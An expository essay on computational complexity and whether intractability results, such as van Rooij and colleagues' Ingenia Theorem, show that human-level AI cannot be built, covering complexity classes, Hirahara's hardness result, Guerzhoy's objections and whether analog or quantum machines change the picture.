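# Could analog or quantum computers make intractable AI problems tractable, and what would that mean for claims that AGI is impossible?

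## Intractable problems and kinds of computer

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Some researchers use its results to argue that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system with the range of human cognitive abilities. The best-known argument comes from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues. They define a formal problem called AI-by-Learning, which is to find a program that imitates human behaviour, given samples of that behaviour. They argue that the time needed to solve it grows too fast for any real machine. Most work on hard problems concerns ordinary digital computers. Analog computers calculate with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, and quantum computers exploit quantum physics, so a limit on digital computers may or may not apply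 to them.

### A search that doubles with every number

The subset-sum problem is to determine whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, if the list is 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79, 83, 92 and 97 and the target is 252, the answer is yes, because 23, 58, 79 and 92 add up to 252. The simplest way to solve the problem is to try every subset. Each number is either included or left out, so ten numbers have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 subsets, which someone with a calculator could get through in a working day.

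Each extra number doubles the number of subsets to check. Suppose a machine checks $10^{18}$ subsets a second, about the rate at which the largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s perform individual arithmetic operations.

| Numbers (n) | Subsets ($2^n$) | Time at $10^{18}$ checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a billionth of a second |
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | about 1 second |
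| 80 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 weeks |
| 90 | $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | 39 years |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40,000 years |

Better hardware barely helps. A machine a thousand times faster can handle about ten more numbers in the same time.

A better method helps much more. It splits the hundred numbers into two groups of fifty, lists all $2^{50}$ sums for each group, sorts the two lists, and looks for a sum in one list that fits a sum in the other. That takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps instead of $2^n$. With enough memory for the lists, the same machine would finish a hundred numbers in under a second, so the 40,000-year figure applies only to exhaustive search. But for two hundred numbers, the better method needs about $2^{100}$ steps, which would again take 40,000 years. In October 2026, roughly $2^{n/2}$ was still the best running time known, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation*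 (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

Multiplying two n-digit numbers with the method children learn at school takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling the number of digits makes the job take about four times as long. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size n, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. From here on, a problem is intractable if no algorithm solves it in polynomial time on a stated class of machines. Claims of intractability that leave out the class of machines cause a good deal of confusion.

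The line between tractable and intractable problems is partly arbitrary. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster than one taking $n^{10000}$ steps on any input anyone will ever have. Theorists keep the line because such algorithms are rare in practice, and because changing the details of the machine or how the input is written down hardly ever changes which problems count as tractable. Aaronson names the switch from classical to quantum computers as one change that might.

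### The classes, and what is proved about them

P is the class of problems that a classical (non-quantum) computer can solve in polynomial time, such as multiplication and sorting a list. If the computer may also toss coins and give a wrong answer with some small probability, the class becomes BPP. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make errors as rare as desired. A proof in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), for example, starts from a machine that errs with probability at most $2^{-n}$. Coin tosses are useful for testing, for example, whether two huge algebraic expressions are equal, because the computer can substitute random numbers into both and check whether the results agree.

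NP is the class of problems whose solutions a classical computer can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. Subset sum is an example, since checking a proposed solution such as 23, 58, 79 and 92 only requires adding up the numbers. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial" as people often assume. Every problem in P is also in NP.

Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction is a tractable way of solving one problem by using a solver for another. For example, a solver for subset sum can also split a pile of weights into two halves of equal total weight, if the target is set to half the total. Subset sum is therefore at least as hard as the splitting problem. Showing that a new problem is hard requires a reduction from a known hard problem to the new one, not the reverse.

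An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, because every one of them reduces to it. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. Subset sum and 3-SAT are both NP-complete. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition has the form "this or that or the other".

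PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. It contains all of NP because memory, unlike time, can be reused. For example, a machine that tries every subset of a hundred numbers can use the same memory for each subset. PSPACE also contains BQP, the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Another class, P/poly, is used in the theory of analog machines. It contains the problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time when given a polynomial-length hint. The hint may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself, and there need not be any way to compute it.

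It has been proved that P lies inside BPP, BPP inside BQP, and BQP inside PSPACE, and that NP lies somewhere between P and PSPACE. Nobody has proved that any two of these classes differ. Most theorists expect that P equals BPP and that P differs from NP, but even P = PSPACE has not been ruled out. Some problems, such as deciding who wins at chess generalised to boards of any size, provably take more than polynomial time on a classical computer, but no problem in NP has been proved to. Inferring that a problem is intractable for classical computers because it is NP-hard therefore requires an unproved assumption. For computers without randomness, the assumption is that P ≠ NP. For computers with randomness, it is that some problem in NP lies outside BPP.

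The Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) states the opinion that P ≠ NP and gives two reasons to believe it. The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for some NP-complete problem, and all have failed. The second, which the post treats as more persuasive, is that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would lead to fast algorithms for all of them.

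The argument from failed attempts became weaker in October 2026, when OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis. This was the 1999 conjecture that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes fewer steps than that for every such c once n is large enough. Human researchers had studied 3-SAT for decades without finding such an algorithm.

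Still, the result is little evidence against P ≠ NP. OpenAI's version runs in about $2^{n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps, which grows far faster than any polynomial. As Fortnow explains in his post, it doesn't improve on known algorithms for subset sum, because translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables. (A reduction preserves the difference between polynomial and non-polynomial time but can lose finer differences.) The algorithm doesn't help in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into any computer.

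In November the evidence shifted back toward P ≠ NP when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue. The proofs show that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is a sum defined like the determinant, which is easy to compute, but without the minus signs. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October refutation, then rose to 96%. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow cautions that such algebraic schemes may be much weaker than ordinary programs, and that settling P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Nearly everyone in the field works with P ≠ NP, but it is still a conjecture, so any argument about AGI that relies on it is also unproven.

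### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness, which means that at least some inputs of each large size are hard. Typical inputs may be easier. In subset sum, for example, suppose there are a hundred numbers, all below 1,000. No subset adds up to more than 100,000, so a program can keep a table of the totals it can reach and update it with each new number. This takes about ten million steps, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second. The hard inputs have long numbers, of about thirty digits each, with no pattern to exploit.

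Many real inputs are easy, or close to it. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches, because modern software solves or closely approximates many practical cases of satisfiability and route planning. For decades, textbooks had instead treated it as a reason to give up on a fast exact algorithm. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow goes further and finds few real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P = NP. That may be too optimistic, but it is consistent with P ≠ NP, which Fortnow believes. A problem can be intractable for classical computers in general even though people solve many cases of it every day.

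### Uncomputable is a different word

Intractable problems are often confused with uncomputable ones, for which no program always gives the right answer, even with unlimited time and memory. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that uncomputable problems exist. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Subset sum with a hundred numbers is computable, because exhaustive search is certain to finish, but the search would take 40,000 years.

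A 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, which Aaronson retells, illustrates the difference between uncomputable and intractable problems. Whether a mathematical statement has a proof of any length is in general uncomputable. Whether it has a proof of at most n symbols is computable, because a machine can test all $2^n$ strings of n binary symbols. For n = 1,000, the universe would run down before the machine finished. Gödel wondered whether a machine could instead find the answer in a number of steps proportional to n or $n^2$, and saw that machines could then do much of mathematicians' work. His question becomes P versus NP if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n.

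The difference between intractability and uncomputability matters for arguments about AGI because they have different remedies. A machine whose running time grows more slowly with the size of the problem could overcome intractability. Only hypercomputation, meaning the computation of functions that no Turing machine can compute in any amount of time, could overcome uncomputability. The philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that minds are not machines is about what machines can do at all, so faster machines would not affect it. The argument by van Rooij and colleagues is about the time and other resources that a computation needs.

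Theorems about uncomputability and intractability concern a problem in full generality, and it is easy to read too much into them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argued from both kinds of result that open questions in mathematics would remain difficult for computers, including AI, to settle. They wrote that the automated successes up to then had come from brute-force search on logically simple statements. Two years later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). It is still true that no program can decide every mathematical statement, and OpenAI's system solved under a tenth of the problems it received. But the limit on all statements was a poor guide to how machines would do on the ones mathematicians cared about.

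### AI problems that are hard in general

Several central tasks in AI are NP-hard or worse, and researchers have known this since the 1980s and 1990s.

Inference in Bayesian networks is one intractable AI problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows showing which facts influence which and a table of probabilities for each. Inference means working out how likely one fact is given some others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. It is in fact #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem instead of finding one. Approximate inference is hard too. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing an error below one half is NP-hard, even though always answering 50% guarantees an error of at most one half.

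Another example is training a neural network. A threshold unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 if not. If weights exist that let a single unit fit all the examples, a standard method finds them in polynomial time. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that for a network of three units, two hidden and one output, it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify a given set of labelled examples correctly. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) use the theorem to distinguish the existence of good weights from the ability to find them, which people often confuse. They also stress that it is a worst-case result and does not make every practical case of training hard. Companies routinely train networks with billions of weights, but they do not need the smallest possible network to fit adversarial examples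 perfectly, which is the problem the theorem addresses.

Planning is harder still. A planner gets a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and has to decide whether some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. With n yes-or-no facts about the world, there are $2^n$ possible situations, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. For example, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 64 discs takes at least $2^{64} - 1$ moves. Reading a plan that long takes more than polynomial time, so we can't use the usual argument for putting a problem in NP, that a solution is quick to check. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning in a standard formalism is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it.

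### Digital, analog, quantum

A digital computer works step by step on discrete symbols, in practice almost always bits. Phones, data centres full of AI chips and the idealised Turing machine are all digital computers, and nearly every neural network in use runs as a program on one. These machines are interchangeable in complexity theory. By the usual standard, spelled out in *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain* (Dunjko and Briegel, 2017), two kinds of machine are equally powerful if each can run the other's algorithms with at most polynomial overhead. Adding more chips makes little difference, since a million processors working in parallel on exhaustive search for subset sum can handle only about twenty more numbers in the same time.

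An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities that vary continuously, such as lengths, voltages or the angles of turning shafts. A slide rule, for example, multiplies by laying two lengths end to end. In the 1930s Vannevar Bush's differential analyser at MIT solved differential equations with rotating wheels and discs. The general method is to build a physical system that obeys the same equations as the problem, let it run, and measure the result. A thousand wires meeting at one point add their currents all at once, whereas a digital machine adds a thousand numbers in many small steps. An ideal analog machine could store infinitely many digits in a single voltage, but a real one can store only a few because every measurement has some error.

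A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. The idea goes back to the early 1980s, when, as Dunjko and Briegel recall, Yuri Manin and Richard Feynman observed that predicting a quantum system's behavior can be intractable for an ordinary computer, even though the system produces that behavior just by evolving. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for splitting a large number into its prime factors. The best known classical method takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps for an n-digit number. This is strong evidence that quantum computers can do things in polynomial time that classical ones cannot, but it isn't proof, because someone might still find a fast classical method. Factoring is in NP but isn't known to be NP-hard, so a fast way to factor wouldn't necessarily give a fast way to solve subset sum.

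The extended Church–Turing thesis claims that a probabilistic classical computer can simulate any physically realisable computer with at most polynomial slowdown. Some theorists once hoped to use it to settle whether a problem is intractable for every kind of computer. Shor's algorithm is the main reason to doubt the thesis. If the thesis is false, an analog or quantum computer might be able to do a task in polynomial time even if that task has been proved intractable for digital computers.

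## The argument that building human-level AI is intractable

AI companies often describe AGI as inevitable and near. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to refute this with a mathematical proof. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, but reject the conclusion that engineers can therefore build a human-like mind in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build one by machine learning under better conditions than any real engineer has, and they call their result the Ingenia Theorem.

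1. Human thinking is a form of computation, so some program produces human behaviour.
2. Building human-level AI by machine learning means solving AI-by-Learning: given samples of human behaviour, find a program of limited length that acts as a human might, at least slightly more often than chance would.
3. Real engineers have worse data and higher standards than Dr. Ingenia, so their task is at least as hard.
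4. Another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, is intractable for classical computers, even with randomness.
5. Anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning in polynomial time on such a computer could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time.
6. Therefore AI-by-Learning is intractable for classical computers, and nobody will build human-level AI by machine learning in the foreseeable future.

Steps 4 and 5 are mathematics. Most of the dispute is about step 2, which turns human behaviour into a formal problem.

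### What Dr. Ingenia has to find

In the formal problem, a situation s is a string of n bits that describes everything relevant to what a person does next. A behaviour b is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the subset that a human might show in situation s. Pairs of situations and behaviours occur in human life with frequencies given by a distribution D. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from D but can't inspect it directly.

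The task is then to take an integer K and a way of sampling from D, and to find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n) over the luck of the sampling, A must satisfy

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The left side is how often the program does something a human might do. The fraction on the right is how often a behaviour picked at random would do the same, and ε(n) is the advantage over chance that Ingenia must achieve. Both δ(n) and ε(n) only have to be "non-negligible", meaning at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed d once n is large. Suppose humans might show 4 of 16 possible behaviours in each situation, so chance is 25%. With n = 1,000 and d = 1, the program needs to be right 25.1% of the time, and the method that produces it may fail 999 times in 1,000.

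Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set this bar very low. They also give Ingenia data without noise, error or sampling bias, whereas real companies train on text scraped from the internet. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The length limit K stands for the memory available to store the program, and the programming language only has to be rich enough to describe simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite state machines. Ingenia also has a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They argue that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

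The theorem is about the difficulty of finding the program. It holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so human thinking could itself be entirely tractable.

### Perfect, or no better than a coin

Perfect-vs-Chance has nothing to do with minds. A computer gets a way of sampling pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with an integer k. It also gets a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most k always computes y correctly from x, or no program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above

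$$\frac{1}{2} + 2^{-n^{1-\gamma}},$$

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. For n = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the excess over one half is about $10^{-151}$. The computer has to determine which case it is in.

Although the two cases are very far apart, Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that distinguishing them is NP-hard. Ker-I Ko had asked around 1990 whether learning programs is NP-hard, and had shown that the most common style of proof in complexity theory could not settle the question.

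Hirahara's hard cases use secret sharing, which splits a secret among several people so that only certain groups can recover it. Suppose recovering a secret bit requires Ann or Bob, and also requires Bob or Carol. Then Bob can recover it alone, and Ann and Carol can recover it together, but Ann alone learns nothing. In each sample, y is a new secret bit and x contains everyone's encrypted share of it. Each person has a key, a long random string that stays the same from sample to sample. A program can read a person's share only if it contains that person's key.

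The shortest program that works contains the keys of the smallest group that can recover the secret, which in this example is Bob alone. A program too short to hold the keys of any such group can only guess. Finding the smallest group is easy with three people, but with thousands of people and a complicated rule it is NP-hard, and so is finding one reasonably close to the smallest.

These cases are hard because the computer has to search for the answer, not because it lacks data. Hirahara proved the result for a computer that is given the circuit that generates the samples. Even without the circuit, a number of samples proportional to the length of the program is enough to determine the answer.

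### From a learner to a contradiction

A reduction links the two problems. If somebody had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning, they could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. The only behaviours would then be 0 and 1, so chance would be one half. They would set Ingenia's length limit K equal to k, give the method samples, and run it to produce a program.

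Next, the procedure tests the program on fresh samples, since it could have memorised the old ones, and counts how often it gets y right. The whole process is repeated many times, and the program with the best score is kept. If that program is right clearly more than half the time, the procedure outputs "perfect", and otherwise it outputs "chance".

For example, suppose that n = 100 and that δ(n) and ε(n) are both 1/100. If a perfect program exists, each run has at least a 1% chance of producing a program that is right at least 51% of the time. After 500 runs, the probability that every run has failed is below 1%. A test on a million fresh samples measures a program's accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points, so a 51% program is easy to distinguish from chance. If no perfect program exists, no program of length k or less can be noticeably better than 50%, so the best score stays close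 to 50%. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so the procedure solves Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, the same procedure would solve every problem in NP, and NP would lie inside BPP. This is a contradiction only if we assume that NP does not lie inside BPP. Van Rooij and colleagues write that they "formally prove" intractability, but as Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, their proof depends on an assumption that nearly all theorists accept and nobody has proved. Assuming only that P ≠ NP would not be quite enough, because both Hirahara's reduction and the test on samples use randomness. The assumption is also about classical computers, so another kind of machine would need its own version.

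I would not put much weight on the missing proof.

Almost every claim of intractability in computer science depends on an assumption of this kind, and other parts of the argument are weaker.

### The limit on length

One of these is the limit K. Hirahara remarks that it is easy to find *some* program that fits the data perfectly. In every hard case that has a perfect program, y depends on whether the number of 1s at certain fixed places in x is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, recovers those places from the samples. The resulting program is only slightly longer than x, since it needs one bit per place in x to record whether that place counts. But it is NP-hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do.

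Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as memory and say that Ingenia can buy more of it. With enough memory for a program slightly longer than one situation, Ingenia could solve all of those cases. Real engineers have that much memory, because a large language model has far more weights than its input has characters. Blum and Rivest's three-unit neural network was hard to train for a similar reason, since their theorem covers only networks of that size.

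A defender could instead assume that certain cryptographic codes are secure. If they are, no tractable method can learn every efficiently computable function, however long the programs it may produce. Leslie Valiant noted this in 1984, in the paper that founded the theory of learnability. But this is a stronger assumption than NP lying outside BPP. Nobody has derived the same conclusion from NP-hardness, and Hirahara cites a 2008 result by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that a broad class of reductions can't establish it unless a tower of complexity classes above NP collapses, which few theorists expect.

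### Which distribution?

Guerzhoy (2024) raises a more serious objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which later appeared in Computational Brain & Behavior, the journal that published the original argument. Guerzhoy observes that the informal problem uses D for the distribution of human behaviour, while the proof uses it for any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time.

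The proof needs the broader meaning, because the reduction gives the learner data such as Hirahara's coded secrets. But a method that learns human behaviour well could fail on coded secrets. It could then produce a human-like AI without being able to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

The proof shows that every tractable learner fails on some distribution, but the conclusion about AGI requires every tractable learner to fail on the human distribution. Guerzhoy grants that the theorem holds if AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution. In that case, the name is misleading, and researchers have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that there are tractable functions no tractable method can learn.

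To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which a program of a few lines can do.

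Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that ImageNet is a narrow task with a fixed list of labels, while human cognition is open-ended. Their paper does distinguish narrow systems, such as chess programs, from general ones. It also extends the theorem to general capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, and argues that building a mind piece by piece can't help, because a tractable way to make and join the pieces would be a tractable way to make the whole. But the reduction uses only two behaviours, 0 and 1, so open-endedness can't explain why the theorem would apply to human cognition and not to ImageNet.

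The mistake resembles a common one about NP-complete problems. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but a computer can solve it in polynomial time if every condition has only two parts ("this or that"). It would be wrong to call these cases intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be like the hard cases, not that it is like the easy ones.

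The same objection undermines step 3, which claims that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Ingenia has cleaner data and a lower target than real engineers, but the proof also requires Ingenia's method to work on every distribution, while real engineers need a method for only one. Because Ingenia's task is harder in this respect, its difficulty doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

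Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Guerzhoy discusses one possible defence, that D is not wholly arbitrary because a computer must be able to sample from it in polynomial time. He finds this defence suggested both in their paper and in a social media post by van Rooij. But the requirement excludes too little, because it still allows distributions in which people constantly utter strings of symbols that no human would produce.

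The best defence for van Rooij and colleagues may be to claim only that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable must have a tractable method and a proof that the method will succeed. The theorem does count against a guarantee that doesn't use knowledge about human behaviour, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But engineers seldom have a proof that a project will work before they start. The lack of one is a reason to be cautious about forecasts, but it falls far short of showing that the project is infeasible.

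### Can anyone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would have to be about human behaviour in particular, and Guerzhoy sees several barriers to this. First, someone would need to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they look at have the regularities of natural images. Nobody has a mathematical description of this structure. One could try to argue that it is loose enough to make D almost arbitrary, but that would be a remarkable discovery and would need its own proof.

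Another barrier is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but the right bias can help enormously on a particular kind of problem. For example, convolutional neural networks look for the same small patterns all over an image, so they learn from photographs far more easily than methods without that preference. Nobody knows whether engineers can find a good enough bias for human behaviour in general, and a proof of intractability would have to rule out that possibility.

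Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a short, fast program for human-like behaviour exists. A "learner" that ignored its samples and printed that program would solve the problem for human behaviour almost at once. Nobody knows how to write such a learner, but complexity theory measures only how long a method takes to run, not how hard it is to invent. So no theorem of this type can show that the human distribution, taken alone, is intractable to learn. The theorem has to cover a whole family of distributions, and someone then has to argue that engineers can't narrow that family down.

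A defender might instead look for human behaviour that is as hard to learn as encryption, since people can carry out encryption algorithms themselves. If someone encrypts each message by hand with a new secret random key, no machine can learn to predict the result from the messages alone. Guerzhoy replies that this is not a natural or interesting learning problem, and that no other human could do it either. In practice, people have small working memories and write down their intermediate steps, which makes learning easier if the data include those steps. Computer code may also already exist for most of the complicated algorithms that people follow.

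### Shortcuts and approximations

The argument about D is part of a wider dispute about whether worst-case results matter for AI. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that they mostly don't. The essay answers a slightly different claim, that AI could never have much greater effects than humans because the problems it would need to solve are NP-hard. But its list of ways around a hard problem is useful here, because the Ingenia Theorem already accounts for some of them.

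| Way round a hard problem | Example | Does the theorem already allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use randomness | Algorithms that are fast but occasionally wrong | Yes |
| Accept an approximate answer | A tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible | Yes |
| Rely on typical inputs being easy | An exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities | No |
| Specialise in one kind of input | Sorting numbers faster than a method for sorting anything | No |
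| Change the task | Floor markings that tell warehouse robots where they are | No |

The most common reply is that approximation would be enough, but this is weak against the theorem because the task is intractable for arbitrary D even if Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij made a similar point about theories on which the brain performs Bayesian inference. Defenders of those theories said that the brain only approximates the answer. The three replied that approximating it can be intractable too, as Dagum and Luby showed for approximations with a guaranteed error below one half.

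Specialising is much more promising. Travelling-salesman software copes with NP-hardness partly by accepting longer tours and partly because real maps are not the hardest possible maps. Whether a learner can benefit in the same way depends on the data it is given. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) describe statistical problems as average-case by nature, which they say has made it challenging to base the problems' hardness on worst-case assumptions. They do derive hardness from NP-hardness for one standard model of learning, but that model requires the learner to handle every distribution, as Ingenia must.

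Average-case difficulty may be what matters for general-purpose prediction. In 2025 Hirahara and Nanashima studied the problem of finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. They proved that if this problem is easy on average, a single polynomial-time method can learn to continue any sequence that an efficient random process generates. On the assumptions that van Rooij and colleagues grant, human behaviour could be such a sequence. The problem may well not be easy on average, since secure codes would then be impossible. Still, the result shows that the existence of some hard inputs is not enough to rule out a universal predictor.

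Theories in cognitive science sometimes describe a human ability as solving an intractable problem. People evidently have the ability, so such a theory must have described it too broadly. Van Rooij and colleagues sensibly recommend looking for a small revision that makes the problem tractable and keeps the theory's main idea. The same advice would apply to AI-by-Learning if machines turned out to learn human-like behaviour well. The natural conclusion would be that a problem about arbitrary distributions was the wrong description of what the machines were doing.

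### The record up to 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that machines will not learn it well. They expect any AI built in the next few decades to be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but goes badly wrong elsewhere. They write that however much such systems improve, they will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations", and add that performance can't scale up to situations of real-world complexity.

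Digital models have since become far more capable. In 2026 OpenAI's system solved hundreds of major open problems in mathematics, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October and proved VP ≠ VNP in November. These models run on ordinary digital computers, to which the theorem applies. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) credits AI and other advances in computing with most of the benefits that P = NP would have brought.

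Van Rooij and colleagues reply that impressive performance is not a rigorous test. A high score measures performance only on a particular set of questions, and researchers tend to treat "better than the previous system" as if it meant "accurate". The paper cites studies in which models of speech, vision and language looked human-like until someone tested them on less familiar material. Van Rooij and colleagues expect this cycle of claims and debunking to continue, and say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough".

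The paper is right that solving open problems doesn't make a system human-like, and if anything it makes the system less like nearly all humans. But AGI is about having the range of human abilities, and a machine could have them while making quite different mistakes from ours. Companies also no longer train models only by imitation. They let models practise on tasks such as proofs and programs, where a computer can check the result, and this gives the models information that no sample of human behaviour contains. The studies cited in the paper also date from 2023 or earlier.

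The theorem also sets a much lower standard than the tests do. A rigorous test may well show that a model differs from people, but to meet the theorem's standard the model only has to beat chance slightly. Suppose a behaviour is a reply of twenty characters, each a letter or a space. There are $27^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$, such replies. Even if a person might give any of a million of them to a certain question, random typing would produce one about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ attempts. Chatbots routinely give replies that a person might have given. Strictly, the definition concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no test at one size can refute the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to make predictions about the models of any particular decade.

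The record is therefore evidence against applying the theorem to human behaviour, but it doesn't show that the mathematics is wrong. Machines have learned a great deal from human data in feasible time, which would be surprising if that data were anything like Hirahara's coded secrets. They may still be unable to learn all of it. OpenAI's system failed on more than nine in ten of the open problems it received, and nobody has a formal test of whether a machine has reached human level. Guerzhoy expects that if a human-level language system ever appears, it will appear before anyone can prove that it is human-level.

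## Whether intractability depends on the machine

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues from computational complexity against the idea of a technological singularity, in which AI improves itself exponentially fast and leaves human intelligence far behind. He argues that some problems would remain out of reach even if hardware kept getting exponentially faster. Suppose computers double in speed every two years. If an algorithm takes $2^n$ steps, each doubling lets it handle an n that is larger by one in the same time. If it takes $n!$ steps (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n), going from n = 20 to n = 21 multiplies the work by 21, which takes almost nine years of faster hardware to offset, and the next increase takes slightly longer.

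Walsh applies his argument to AI running on computers that "obey our traditional models of computation", and explicitly allows that machines beyond those models might avoid the limit. He also grants that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, but notes that there are limits on how good approximate methods can be. His argument does not rule out AGI. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only the runaway growth.

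Van Rooij and colleagues make no exception for any type of computer. They call building a human-like mind "intrinsically computationally intractable", and they let Dr. Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, use any learning method, present or future. But their proof makes the learning method part of a probabilistic classical algorithm, so it covers future methods only if they run on classical computers. Theorists commonly leave out the type of computer because most of them treat intractability as a property of the problem.

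### One computer imitating another

There is good reason to think that intractability doesn't depend on which digital computer is used. In 1984 Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas stated the invariance thesis, which says that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead in time and a constant factor in memory.

A Turing machine with one long tape and one short scratch tape can imitate a phone. The phone can fetch a number from anywhere in its memory in one step, while the Turing machine has to move along its tape one square at a time. To imitate the phone, the Turing machine keeps a list on the long tape of the address and contents of every memory cell the phone has used. When the phone adds two numbers and stores the sum, the Turing machine writes the first number's address on the scratch tape and sweeps along the list until it finds a match. It then makes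 a second sweep for the other number and a third to store the sum.

If the phone's program takes T steps, the list has at most about T entries. Each step requires up to three sweeps of the list, so the imitation visits at most about $3T^2$ entries. A slow method of sorting $n$ names takes about $n^2$ steps, so sorting 1,000 names takes about a million, which a phone can do in a millisecond. The Turing machine may have to visit three trillion entries, which would take 50 minutes at a billion entries a second.

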